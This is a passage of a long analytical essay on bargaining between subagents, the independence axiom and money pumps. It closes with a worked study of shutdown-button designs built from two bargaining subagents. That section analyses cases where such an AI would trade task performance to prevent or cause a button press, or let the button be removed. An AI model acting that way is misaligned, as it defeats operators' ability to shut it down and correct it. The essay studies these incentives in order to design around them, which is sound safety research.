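He argues for maximising the sum by comparing it with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives both agents the same amount h on this scale. Suppose the sum rule gives them x and y. Since (h, h) was available, x + y must be at least 2h. If an agent is equally likely to face a situation or its mirror image, it expects (x + y)/2 from the sum rule, which is at least h. So an agent that doesn't know which side it will be on should prefer the sum rule.

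This argument depends heavily on the mirror images being equally likely. In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai, who had raised the paperclip problem, pointed out that if Alice and Carol both value resources linearly and Alice owns slightly more, she gets everything. For example, if Alice has 10 units and Carol has 9, each unit counts as 1/9 for Alice and 1/10 for Carol, so all 19 go to Alice. Another commenter noticed that Alice would then have to refuse a gift that benefits them both. If someone offered 2 units to Alice and 4 to Carol before they merged, Carol would have 13 units to Alice's 12 and would take all 25.

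In another example from the discussion, Alice meets either Carol, who is now slightly richer than she is, or Dave, who owns almost nothing. Alice risks losing everything half the time for a chance to gain almost nothing the other half. Armstrong replied that he had assumed complete ignorance about whom one will meet, and that Alice would prefer the other rules if she knew this much. This is a big concession, because few agents are so ignorant of their own position. Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* makes a similar argument more formally. Under certain conditions, the relative utilitarian rule gives each person a higher expected utility than any other rule that ignores how we scale their utilities.

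Armstrong also accepted that one party might lose from a particular deal, as when the highest sum is at (1/2, −1/4), because it could expect to gain from other deals. A commenter objected that the only way to guarantee a gain for both parties is to choose such an outcome first and then derive the weights from it. A single bargain over policies works this way, because the subagents agree on a policy that is better for everyone than disagreement, and the weights follow from that policy. They still need some idea of which situations will arise, but they don't have to assume that every situation is as likely as its mirror image.

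### When the subagents disagree about the odds

So far Ana and Ben have agreed on all the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that when subagents disagree about probabilities, a composite that keeps its weights fixed can miss a plan that some subagents prefer and none oppose. To avoid this, it has to raise or lower each subagent's weight according to how well that subagent's beliefs predicted what the composite has observed.

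Suppose only the desk is available. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. They could agree that Ana gets the desk if it rains and Ben gets it if it doesn't. Ana expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from this agreement, and Ben expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Both expect more than from a coin toss, which is worth 1.5 to Ana and 1 to Ben.

Nash's rule also selects this agreement if each person uses their own beliefs. The gains of 2.4 and 1.2 make Ana's weight half of Ben's. Once the weather is known, we multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to that weather. If it rains, Ana's weight doubles relative to Ben's and the two become equal, so she gets the desk. If it stays dry, her weight falls to a sixth of his.

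The weather doesn't affect who needs a desk, yet it permanently changes how the couple trade off Ana's interests against Ben's. They follow one plan, but they don't maximise the expected value of one fixed utility function. So a single bargain guarantees VNM behaviour only if the subagents have the same beliefs, at least about events the plan depends on.

### Ngo's objection: nobody can bargain over everything

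The argument for a weighted sum also assumes that the subagents can list every policy and will stick to the one they choose. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks this idealisation hides the important part of the problem. In 2025 he outlined an approach called coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a coalition of subagents that both cooperate and compete, and each subagent as a smaller coalition. He hopes for one theory that applies to minds, companies and countries.

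In Ngo's example, two agents, Alice and Bob, have utilities linear in how much cake they get. They face the same problem as the paperclip and staple makers. A merged agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has more weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so the tiniest incentive could decide who gets everything. If Alice and Bob tossed a coin before merging, the loser would have a strong reason to back out of the merger. More generally, Ngo objects that nothing protects their separate interests after they merge. They might want the merged agent to care about fairness between them, but no choice of weights can express that.

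One commenter replied with the argument about the frontier. Two merging agents may bargain over how to share the gains, but they have no reason to accept a merger that could be improved for both of them, and every merger that can't be improved in this way maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. If the frontier is curved at the agreed point, they don't need to toss a coin. If it is straight there, they can toss a weighted coin to choose between the two ends of the straight section, then build an agent that pursues the chosen end. The commenter expected that realistic agents, who care about more than one cake, would mostly face curved frontiers.

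The commenter also noticed a technical problem with the coin. If a straight stretch of the frontier runs smoothly into a curve at each end, no weights select only one end, because any weights that select an end make the whole stretch equally good. The agents can get as close as they like to an end by changing the weights slightly, or they can maximise in rounds.

Ngo replied with the example of a marriage in which each spouse makes some of the decisions. If they can't always talk first, some of their decisions will clash, which is inefficient. They could reach the frontier if one spouse decided everything and gave the other's utility its proper weight. But the other would be foolish to agree, because the spouse in charge would have no reason to keep a promise to do that. So both keep some power and accept the inefficiency, as countries do when they choose democracy. Ngo considers the relevant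 mergers to be those that existing agents can build without giving one of them all the power, and these may not reach the frontier.

Another commenter defended using the sum for cakes. Suppose Alice and Bob have a budget of 2, and a cake will cost 1 for one of them and 2 for the other, with equal chances of it being cheaper for either. If they split the budget evenly, one gets a whole cake and the other gets half, so each expects 0.75 cakes. If they spend it all on whoever's cake is cheaper, each has a half chance of getting two cakes, so each expects 1. The indifferent agent that Ngo dismissed does better for both of them in expectation.

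Ngo agreed with the calculation but said it fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob would each have a reason to lie about costs. Whoever turned out to be expensive would want to leave. A friend of Alice's could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, diverting Bob's resources to her.

A third commenter suggested addressing the trust problem by having the two agents jointly supervise the construction of a successor, so that both know exactly what it will do. Ngo thought this could work for agents with an explicit utility function, but not for a neural network that nobody can interpret. An agent might even change its own goals before the merger to get a better deal, for instance by making itself furious whenever it gets no cake.

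The argument about the frontier is sound for agents who can write a complete policy and hold each other to it, but Ngo is right that it has little bearing on agents who can't. For example, suppose Ana and Ben agree on a policy that covers only the desk and the bicycle, and then the piano turns up unexpectedly. If they keep their equal weights, Ana gets both the piano and the desk, which leaves her with a total of 12 and Ben with 3. Ben would never have accepted equal weights if he had foreseen this. If they had both thought the piano had more than a 1/6 chance of turning up, Nash's rule would have given Ben at least some chance of the desk. A composite that keeps its old weights stays consistent, but its subagents no longer have their original reason for choosing them.

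Ngo therefore proposes that subagents bargain over how to make decisions, and choose a procedure that also works for problems they haven't foreseen. He wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible, meaning each subagent does best by following it honestly. His suggestions include auctions for control over plans and votes over values. One commenter objected that any procedure counts as incentive-compatible if its description includes the subagents' lies, so the condition rules nothing out. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but a procedure subagents can trust is still worth having.

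Ngo's simplest example is the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Suppose Ben divides the desk and the bicycle into two piles and Ana picks one. If he knows her tastes, he puts the items in separate piles, she takes the desk, and they reach (3, 3) without a contract or an exchange rate. If the piano is there too, he puts it in one pile and the desk and the bicycle in the other. Ana takes the piano, so Ben gets the desk and the bicycle. Both outcomes are on the frontier, but adding the piano changes who gets the desk, as it does under Nash's rule.

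## Follow the composite through a sequence of choices

When Ana and Ben bargained over the desk and the bicycle separately, they wasted something they both wanted. Decision theorists usually make a harsher criticism of agents that violate independence. They say a trader can money-pump such an agent, much like an agent with cyclic preferences, except that a chance event must occur partway through the pump.

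### How to build the pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B when it has to choose between them, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. *On The Independence Axiom* describes how a trader can exploit it:

1. The agent holds the toss between A and C. For a small fee, the trader offers to replace A with B, and the agent accepts.
2. The coin lands. If the agent gets C, it has paid a fee for a change that made no difference.
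3. If the agent gets B, then C is no longer possible and the agent prefers A again. It pays a second fee to swap back.

Whichever way the coin lands, the agent ends up with what it would have had by doing nothing, minus one or two fees.

Alice and Bob are vulnerable to this. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, but with an 80% chance of a job in California, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback. If their plan had Boston as the fallback, they would pay to change it to Atlanta, which raises their Nash product from 0.288 to 0.3096. If the job then fell through, they would pay again to switch back to Boston, which raises the product from 0.18 to 0.24.

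The economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of reasoning into a general argument in 1988. He placed two conditions on an agent that faces a series of chance events and choices. The first, dynamic consistency, is that the agent carries out the plan it made at the start. The second, consequentialism, here means that its choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. If we also treat a two-stage gamble as equivalent to its one-stage version, any agent that meets both conditions satisfies independence.

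An agent that violates independence must therefore give up one of the two, and only giving up the first exposes it to the pump. Theorists disputed for years how much dynamic consistency alone restricts preferences. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) lists results ranging from no restriction to full expected utility, depending on what else the theorist assumes.

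### Toss again, and again

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives the best-known case. A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. One child wins the toss. The other can point out that she still has the treat and still prefers a toss, so she ought to toss again.

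The pair with the concert ticket has the same problem. Suppose the first person wins the toss. If the pair then scores its options afresh, with a disagreement point of (0, 0), a new toss beats letting the winner keep the ticket, just as the first toss beat an outright gift. This holds even if each new toss takes so long that whoever goes misses a tenth of what is left of the concert. The first new toss is then worth 0.45 to each person, for a product of 0.2025, while letting the winner keep the ticket has a product of 0. The same comparison comes up after every toss, so after ten new tosses one person has a ticket to the last 35% of the concert, and the pair still prefers to toss again.

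The losses are this large because the loser of each toss gets zero. If the loser instead gets the signed poster, worth 0.2, the pump stops by itself. The pair gives up part of the concert for each of nine new tosses, then keeps the result, with 39% of the concert left.

Dekel and colleagues mention a worse version, in which the agent slightly prefers one of the two sure outcomes. A pair that slightly preferred giving the ticket to the first person would never give it to the second, whatever the result of the toss. If the second person won, the pair would rather toss again, and if it could not toss again, it would rather give the ticket to the first person.

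### Who can refuse the second toss

All of this depends on the disagreement point. When that point is (0, 0), nobody goes to the concert unless both people agree, even after the coin has landed. The loser can therefore refuse to let the winner go until they toss again. Nash's rule treats them as equals because neither can get anything without the other.

Now suppose the winner holds the ticket and will go to the concert if the talks fail. The disagreement point is then (1, 0). A new toss would cut the winner's expected utility from 1 to 0.45, so the winner vetoes it and the pump never starts.

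More generally, if the disagreement point is always what the subagents currently hold, the composite is a committee with vetoes, and no series of trades can exploit it. This holds even when chance events come between the trades, because they don't change any subagent's expected utility on average. It would also protect Alice and Bob, because Bob would veto the first swap, which lowers his expected utility from 0.96 to 0.86.

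Alice and Bob also have the same drawback as other committees with vetoes. They are safe only because they are stuck with whichever fallback they happened to start with.

Whether the disagreement point moves depends on who owns the good, which the subagents' utilities don't determine. Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, mention with approval an explanation that we shouldn't toss again because the winner owns the good once the coin has landed. Ownership helps a pair of bargainers more than it helps Machina's mother, because her children have no veto and her reason for keeping to the result has to come from her own preferences.

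### Ways to stop the pump and what they cost

*The composite can carry out its original plan.* The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea, which he called resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent considers everything that might happen, picks the best complete plan, and follows it without re-evaluating along the way. A resolute ticket pair tosses once and keeps the result, as planned. *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) also points to resolute choice as a remedy when people care about the fairness of a procedure and not only its outcome.

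Keeping to the plan means giving up consequentialism. After the toss, the pair has to choose an option with a product of 0 over one with a product of 0.2025, even though the other half of the plan can no longer happen. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that this isn't irrational, since people often honour commitments that have become disadvantageous. They do, but usually for a reason, such as a contract or a reputation.

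*Keep counting the outcomes that did not happen.* Machina's own answer, as Dekel and colleagues describe it, is that an agent's later preferences should take into account the risks it has already borne. On this view, the agent doesn't have to overrule its present preference for a new toss, because it doesn't have one. After the first person wins, the pair should score each option as part of the whole lottery, including the half in which the second person would have won:

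| After the first person wins | First person's overall chance | Second person's overall chance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the result | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Toss again for free | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/16 |

Tossing again is unfair to the winner, even if it costs nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson give the same answer to Machina's puzzle.

The drawback is that the agent needs to know what it would have done if things had gone differently. The second row assumes that the pair would have let the second person keep the ticket. Suppose instead that the pair would have tossed again in that case too, and that each new toss means missing a tenth of the concert. Keeping the result now gives overall expected utilities of 0.725 and 0.225, with a product of 0.163, while tossing again gives 0.45 each, with a product of 0.2025. So a pair that believes it would have tossed again in the other case has a reason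 to toss again in this one. To rule this out, the pair has to choose a whole plan and assume it would have followed it, which brings us back to resolute choice.

*Refuse to update.* Garrabrant himself considered the pump against Alice and Bob. In his version, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, the job falls through, and someone offers to let them move to Boston for a penny. He said they don't want to switch, because Bob does extremely well in the possible worlds where he gets the job and so can accept a worse outcome in this one. They would pay the penny if California had never been a possibility, but they still take that possibility into account. Garrabrant called this being updateless, a term AI researchers use for agents that choose the policy that looked best before they learned which possible world they are in.

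This goes further than McClennen, whose resolute agent keeps promises it made, because an updateless agent also keeps promises it would have made. Garrabrant also imagined that Bob gets the offer, the couple decide to go, and the funding disappears overnight, when they have never discussed Atlanta and Boston. He thought they could work out which fallback they would have chosen and move to Atlanta anyway. A commenter objected that, in the actual world, Bob still wants to live in Boston. Garrabrant answered that he was describing the couple's preferences, not Bob's. But Bob is the one who has to move, and that is a lot to ask of him because of a conversation that never took place.

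A sophisticated agent predicts that it will rescore its options later, and plans around that by working backwards from the last choice. Such an agent can still lose something for nothing, even though *On The Independence Axiom* counts it as immune to money pumps because it never makes a plan that it won't follow. Suppose the pair with the concert ticket will get ten chances to toss again. It knows that it will accept the tenth, so it turns down the first nine. It still misses a tenth of the concert for nothing, but that is much better than missing two thirds.

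Sophisticated agents also protect themselves in strange ways. This pair would give up 5% of the concert to have the coin taken away after the first toss. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that people who care about fair chances will avoid free information in the same way. Alice and Bob would want to settle on Atlanta before hearing about the job, because if they heard first, they would choose Boston. An agent that satisfies the VNM axioms never gives anything up to lose an option or to avoid learning something.

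### A sequence that makes everyone worse off

Each money pump so far has needed someone to collect the fees, or at least a series of odd offers. Gustafsson's (2021) *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* presents a case with one coin flip, one choice after it, and no exploiter.

His target is a theory in ethics. According to prioritarianism, benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them are. The ex-ante version works out each person's expected well-being, applies a function f to it, and adds up the results:

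f(Ana's expectation) + f(Ben's expectation)

The function is strictly increasing, so more is always better, and strictly concave, so each extra unit counts for less than the one before.

The Nash product is a rule of exactly this kind. With the disagreement point at (0, 0),

log(ab) = log a + log b

and the logarithm is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Ranking lotteries by the product gives the same order as ranking them by its logarithm, so whenever both subagents gain, a composite that follows Nash's rule is an ex-ante prioritarian with f = log. Segal's rule, which adds the square roots of the expected utilities, is another member of the family.

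In this numerical version of Gustafsson's case, a fair coin decides which menu Ana and Ben face, and they choose after it lands. Both menus include an equal division worth (1, 1). The heads menu also includes a division worth (1.75, 0.5), and the tails menu includes one worth (0.5, 1.75). To keep the case simple, they can't use any other lotteries.

After the coin has landed, the equal division has a product of 1 and the unequal one has a product of 0.875. So they choose the equal division, whichever way it lands. But compare the four possible plans before the toss:

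| Plan | Ana | Ben | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unequal on heads only | 1.375 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Unequal on tails only | 0.75 | 1.375 | 1.03 |
| Unequal on both | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.27 |

The two subagents end up following the plan that their own bargaining rule ranks worst of the four, and both would have had higher expected utility under the fourth plan.

Gustafsson proves that every strictly concave f leads to such a case. Concavity means that one person's loss can outweigh a slightly larger gain to the other. We can therefore always find an unequal division that f ranks below the equal one even though its total is higher. We offer this division if the coin lands one way and its mirror image if it lands the other.

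Ana and Ben faced this kind of loss when they waited to find out whether their neighbour would give away the desk or the bicycle. Gustafsson's version is harder to avoid. Predicting later choices doesn't help, because each choice is the last one. Using current holdings as the disagreement point doesn't help either, because vetoes only stop a composite from losing what it has, and here the loss is a gain it never makes. If Ana and Ben already hold the equal division, Ben vetoes the change on heads and Ana vetoes it on tails.

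One might reply that the best plan isn't really available, since Ana and Ben know they won't stick to it. Gustafsson answers that the only reason they won't is the rule they follow, and that rule is what we are trying to assess.

### Does commitment answer him?

If Ana and Ben choose the last plan before the toss and carry it out, the problem disappears. Gustafsson raises two objections to a resolute form of ex-ante prioritarianism that works this way, calculating everyone's expectations from one privileged moment.

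The first is that any choice of moment seems arbitrary. Suppose we pick the first choice an agent ever faces. If Ana makes the decision after heads, Ben makes it after tails, and neither has faced a choice before, each will calculate from a point after the toss and choose the equal division, so both lose again. We could instead pick the beginning of time, but it is doubtful that people who might never have existed had any expected well-being then.

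His second objection is that the resolute version abandons the idea behind the theory. On heads, it selects the division that leaves Ben with 0.5 and Ana with 1.75, even though both could have had 1. Someone who believes that the worse off should come first can hardly accept that, since Ben's chance of doing well on tails has already passed.

Both objections are weaker against a composite agent than against a moral theory. Bargainers have a natural privileged moment, when they sign their agreement. They also aren't committed to putting the worse off first. Nash's rule is concave because of how the subagents share their gains, and Ben can accept 0.5 on heads in exchange for 1.75 on tails.

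The committed couple's gains under the plan are equal, so their weights are equal. The unequal division then has a sum of 2.25, compared with 2 for the equal one. Because the weights stay fixed after the toss, the couple chooses the unequal division on both heads and tails, without needing to remember the reason for the plan.

Commitment also stops the pump in the earlier cases. If the ticket pair keeps the equal weights from its original bargain, it won't pay for a second toss, because that would lower the weighted sum from 1 to 0.9. Alice and Bob's plan gives them gains of 0.36 and 0.86. If they weight their utilities by the reciprocals of those gains, Atlanta scores 2.02 and Boston 1.76, so they refuse to pay the penny. In each case, the composite acts like an expected-utility maximiser once it has committed to a plan, and only the original choice of plan still violates independence.

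So commitment answers Gustafsson's argument if the subagents can bind themselves before the coin lands, but not otherwise. Without a binding agreement, Ben would gain 0.5 on heads by breaking it, and his utility function includes no penalty for doing so.

Bradley and Stefánsson offer a reason to keep such agreements without enforcement. They hold that chances can be valuable in themselves, so a fair toss benefits both people, and ignoring its result would destroy that benefit. A far-sighted decision-maker can then expect to stick to the plan because doing so will still be best. This may well explain how decent people behave, but subagents who care only about outcomes, like the two people who want the ticket, don't have this reason. They need a contract, or somebody to hand over the ticket as soon as the coin lands.

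### How much a possible pump proves

A money pump shows what an agent would do if someone made it particular offers. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) asks how much that matters to the argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility because anything else would leave them open to exploitation.

Bales points out that an agent loses nothing to a purely hypothetical money pump. To run a real one, somebody has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods involved. People with that much power over an agent can usually find easier methods, such as fraud or threats, which work equally well on agents that satisfy every axiom. Making preferences consistent also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic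 preferences, yet they survive ruthless competition. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility without making them do so fully.

These points work well against the pump with two fees but less well against Gustafsson's case, which needs only a coin and two ordinary menus. Bales acknowledges in a note that events can lead an agent into a bad sequence without an exploiter, although he thinks this justifies only a limited immunity. Such events are common for bargaining subagents. Whenever they share out gains one at a time under a rule that favours whoever is behind, they risk passing up trades across time that would benefit them all.

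*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) gives a more philosophical reply, arguing that if an agent values certain prospects for their own sake, doing badly over a sequence of choices doesn't prove it irrational. A pair that valued tossing itself could say that it got what it wanted each time. This defence may work for a single person, but it is much less convincing for a composite, because we can check the result against the subagents' own utilities. After ten tosses, the two people who wanted to see the concert have given up two thirds of it, and neither of them cared about tossing coins.

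Recent work has made the case against such agents simpler, but it relies on an assumption that Machina would reject. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) consider people who prefer to bet on known chances. Suppose half the balls in one urn are red and half are black, while another urn has an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. Suppose they then learn whether the balls drawn from the two urns match. If the colours match, a bet on red pays the same from either urn, and so does a bet on black. If they differ, a bet on red from one urn pays the same as a bet on black from the other. Elga and Gustafsson show that at least one of the two original preferences must disappear whichever answer people learn, and argue that anyone who can foresee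 this is open to a money pump.

Their argument is about unknown chances, but the pair's preference for tossing a coin for the ticket disappears in the same way. Once the pair knows how the coin will land, the toss is no better than giving the ticket to one of them outright, as with the donated kidney.

The crucial assumption, which Elga and Gustafsson call Learning Elimination, is that possibilities an agent has ruled out no longer matter to its choices. They illustrate it with a draw from the numbers 1 to 500. If you learn that the winning number is either 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay on those numbers. The assumption is very hard to deny for one person comparing tickets, but if two people had agreed to share a risk, it is what the winner and loser of the toss would argue about.

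## A worked case: an AI with a shutdown button and two subagents

An AI with almost any goal will achieve less if it is shut down, so it has a reason to keep people away from its shutdown button. If its designers reward it for shutting down, it may instead have a reason to press the button itself. The shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015, is the task of designing an AI with neither incentive. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their requirements: the AI should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent the button from being pressed nor cause it to be, build the same behaviour into any new agents it creates, and otherwise carry out its task.

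In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) suggested building an AI with a shutdown button out of two bargaining subagents. They presented the design as a way past one old obstacle, not as a full solution. It is a good test case because the subagents have different goals and different beliefs about what will happen.

### Two subagents and a fixed button

The AI takes one action, then someone presses the button or doesn't, and then the AI sees whether the button was pressed and acts again. The task subagent gets utility from normal work, and the shutdown subagent gets utility from shutting down. Both must agree on each action, so each has a veto. If they don't agree, the AI takes a default action, such as doing nothing. This default is the disagreement point in their bargaining.

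The new idea is that each subagent plans as if the button's state were fixed by intervention, at "unpressed" for the task subagent and at "pressed" for the shutdown subagent. Fixing a variable by intervention means setting it from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it but it still has its usual effects. For example, a falling barometer needle is normally evidence of rain, but if you push the needle down with your finger, its position tells you nothing about the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention that sets X to x as do(X = x). Each subagent therefore assumes that nothing in the world can influence the button.

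Wentworth and Lorell let the subagents sign binding contracts and expect them to start with a bet. The task subagent offers to give up all control of the second action if someone presses the button. It expects to lose nothing by this, because it is certain that nobody will. The shutdown subagent is certain that someone will press the button, so it offers to give up all control if nobody does. The AI therefore keeps working if nobody presses the button and shuts down if someone does.

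The vetoes matter at the first step. Suppose the AI can build a factory, and the subagents value its options as follows, each with the button fixed its own way:

| First action | Task subagent | Shutdown subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Build a factory that obeys the button | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Build a factory that ignores the button | 0.9 | 0 |

The task subagent would like the factory that ignores the button, but the shutdown subagent vetoes it. They both accept the one that obeys.

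This depends on the 0.6. If the shutdown subagent preferred inaction to everything else, it would veto every action and the AI would never work. Wentworth and Lorell admit that they don't know how to write a suitable utility function. The veto might also block things the designers want. A commenter imagined an investment that uses up 1 unit now and returns 10 at every later step. If the shutdown subagent cares about the same units, it expects only a loss, because it is sure that the AI will stop before any return arrives. Wentworth replied that its utility function may not depend on those units. Even if it does, the task subagent could offer something else in exchange.

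The design doesn't protect the button, either. The shutdown subagent wouldn't veto removing it, because it plans as if the button will be pressed anyway. Neither subagent has any particular reason to keep the operators alive.

### Why the button has to be fixed and not just assumed

A commenter's example shows what goes wrong if the task subagent considers only the cases in which nobody presses the button. The AI is in a lottery whose prize includes control of its own button. There are three equally likely cases: the AI loses and someone presses the button, the AI loses and nobody presses it, or the AI wins and decides whether to press it. Winning is worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent, and everything else is worth 0.

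| What the AI plans to do if it wins | Task subagent, averaging over unpressed cases | Shutdown subagent, averaging over pressed cases | Task subagent, button fixed | Shutdown subagent, button fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Don't press | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If each subagent averages only over the cases that match its assumption, both want the AI not to press the button after a win, because the win then counts for the task subagent and not for the shutdown subagent. They therefore agree to manipulate the button. If an intervention fixes the button's state instead, a win counts for both subagents whatever the AI plans, so neither gains from the AI's choice.

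Wentworth and Lorell are less confident about this than about their other claims, because bets with outsiders who have ordinary beliefs might still give the AI a reason to interfere.

### Multiplying the utilities

Wentworth and Lorell didn't say which bargaining rule the subagents should use. That same month, A.H. (2024) tried multiplying the subagents' utilities in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*. The task utility depends only on the AI's actions. The shutdown utility is high if someone presses the button and the AI shuts down, 0 if someone presses it and the AI carries on, and some middle value m if nobody presses it.

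The 0 ensures that the AI obeys a press, because carrying on would make the whole product 0. The trouble comes earlier, when the AI can still affect whether there will be a press. Suppose the task utility is 0.8 if the AI keeps working and 0.3 if it shuts down halfway, and the shutdown utility after an obeyed press is 1. A press is then worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to the composite, and no press is worth 0.8m. There are three possibilities, which A.H. takes from Soares and colleagues:

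- If m is 0.3, no press is worth only 0.24, so the AI will give up some of its task utility to get the button pressed.
- If m is 0.5, no press is worth 0.4, so the AI will give up some to prevent a press. Suppose it can cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10% by doing its task 5% worse. Its expected score rises from 0.35 to 0.37.
- If m is 0.375, both are worth 0.3 and the AI doesn't care. But this is a coincidence. If a better first action raised the 0.8 to 0.9, the AI would start to resist again.

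Wentworth replied that the interventions were the main thing missing, since they are what removes the incentive to manipulate the button.

There is another difference, which A.H. doesn't mention. This AI maximises the expected value of the product, whereas Nash's rule maximises the product of the expected values. A.H. suggests that Nash bargaining may fail here because it turns the composite into a utility maximiser. That is true of the expected product, which satisfies every VNM axiom and can override what both subagents want, but it isn't true of Nash's rule. With m = 0.5 and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the scores are:

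| Chance of a press | Expected product | Nash product, ordinary beliefs | Nash product, button fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A.H.'s AI prefers that the button never be pressed. Under Nash's own rule with ordinary beliefs, the AI would try to bring the chance of a press to exactly 30%, which is also manipulation. The last column is the only case where the AI has no reason to manipulate the button, because the task subagent expects 0.8 and the shutdown subagent expects 1 whatever the real chance of a press is.

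### The dispute about independence

A commenter on the proposal wrote that the composite "definitely violates independence", because it should prefer a lottery on whether the button is pressed to knowing for certain that it will or won't be. Wentworth replied that this isn't obvious, because the lottery is one of many things the subagents negotiate over, so they might settle on a sure option and make up for it elsewhere.

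The commenter's description fits the column for Nash's rule with ordinary beliefs. That composite prefers a 30% chance of a press to both a certain press and no press, which no expected-utility maximiser could do. But the proposal doesn't use ordinary beliefs about the button. Once it is fixed, the composite is indifferent between a certain press, no press and any lottery over the two, so its preferences about the button itself don't violate any axiom.

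Perhaps the commenter meant a lottery over who controls the second action. Suppose each subagent gets utility 1 if it has control in the case it plans for and 0 otherwise. With the task subagent's utility listed first, permanent control by the task subagent gives (1, 0), permanent control by the shutdown subagent gives (0, 1), and a coin toss between them gives (0.5, 0.5). Letting the button decide gives (1, 1), because each subagent is certain the button will give it control. The composite strictly prefers this to permanent control by either subagent, and would do so even if it ranked options only by the sum of the utilities.

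That preference is closer to taking an umbrella only when it rains than to the concert ticket case. Shutting down after a press and shutting down without one are different outcomes, and the shutdown subagent cares only about the first. The standard we used for fair tosses therefore lets us describe them separately, and an ordinary utility function then fits the preference.

The commenter is right about some other choices. Suppose that before anyone touches the button, the AI has one hour on a test computer, which only one subagent can use. Both subagents agree that a certain coin is fair. If they use Nash's rule to bargain over the hour separately from everything else, they will toss the coin for it. The composite then strictly prefers the toss to giving the hour to either subagent, so it violates independence just as the pair with the ticket did.

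Wentworth answers that they needn't bargain over the hour alone. One could take it and give something up in another part of the deal, as Ana and Ben did with the desk and the bicycle. This works only if they have something else to trade and the contract is binding. If the hour is all they have to share, any sure option leaves one of them with nothing, so they go back to tossing for it.

Another commenter doubted that the designers could decide the outcome of the bargaining. Wentworth and Lorell want to give the task subagent most of the bargaining power, but a subagent with a real veto can threaten to block everything unless it gets an equal share. Making some vetoes work only part of the time might help, though the commenter thought this would break other parts of the proposal.

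Wentworth also claimed, more generally, that if the argument of *Why Not Subagents?* extends to this case, the two subagents should combine into some kind of expected-utility maximiser. The probability it assigns to the button being pressed would then mostly reflect the subagents' bargaining power, not the evidence. To check this, we need to know what happens when subagents disagree about facts.

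### When subagents disagree about the odds

Dai gave an early example in 2008, alongside the one about paperclips and staples. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each try costs $1, which would otherwise buy something worth 2. The contents are worth 3 to each AI. Each AI is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is.

If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own guess, so it tries. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, the new AI gives each guess a 45% chance. Trying either guess is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so it tries neither. Each of the original AIs can foresee this and refuses to merge, even though they disagree only about the combination.

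Ways of combining beliefs other than averaging also have problems. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form their beliefs only from the members' beliefs and their values only from the members' values. They required the group to adopt any belief all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. They proved that such a group must take its beliefs from one member alone.

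Letting beliefs and values mix doesn't produce a compromise between two expected-utility maximisers who differ in both. Teddy Seidenfeld and two co-authors showed in 1989 that if a third maximiser respects all their shared strict preferences, it must have the same preferences as one of the two. Their follow-up, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, lets the value of a prize depend on which state of the world comes about. In general there is still no compromise, as long as we can separate the agent's probabilities from its utilities. If we can't, many compromises are possible, but the agent's choices no longer reveal what it believes.

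### Critch's theorem

When Ana and Ben disagreed about the rain, their weights had to shift towards whoever predicted the weather better. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the general rule for two players who jointly build a machine to act for them. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He proves that the machine's policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it always picks the action that maximises

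w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂]

Here P₁(observations) is the probability the first player would have assigned to the machine's observations so far, given the machine's actions. E₁[U₁] is the first player's expected utility from here on, according to its own beliefs.

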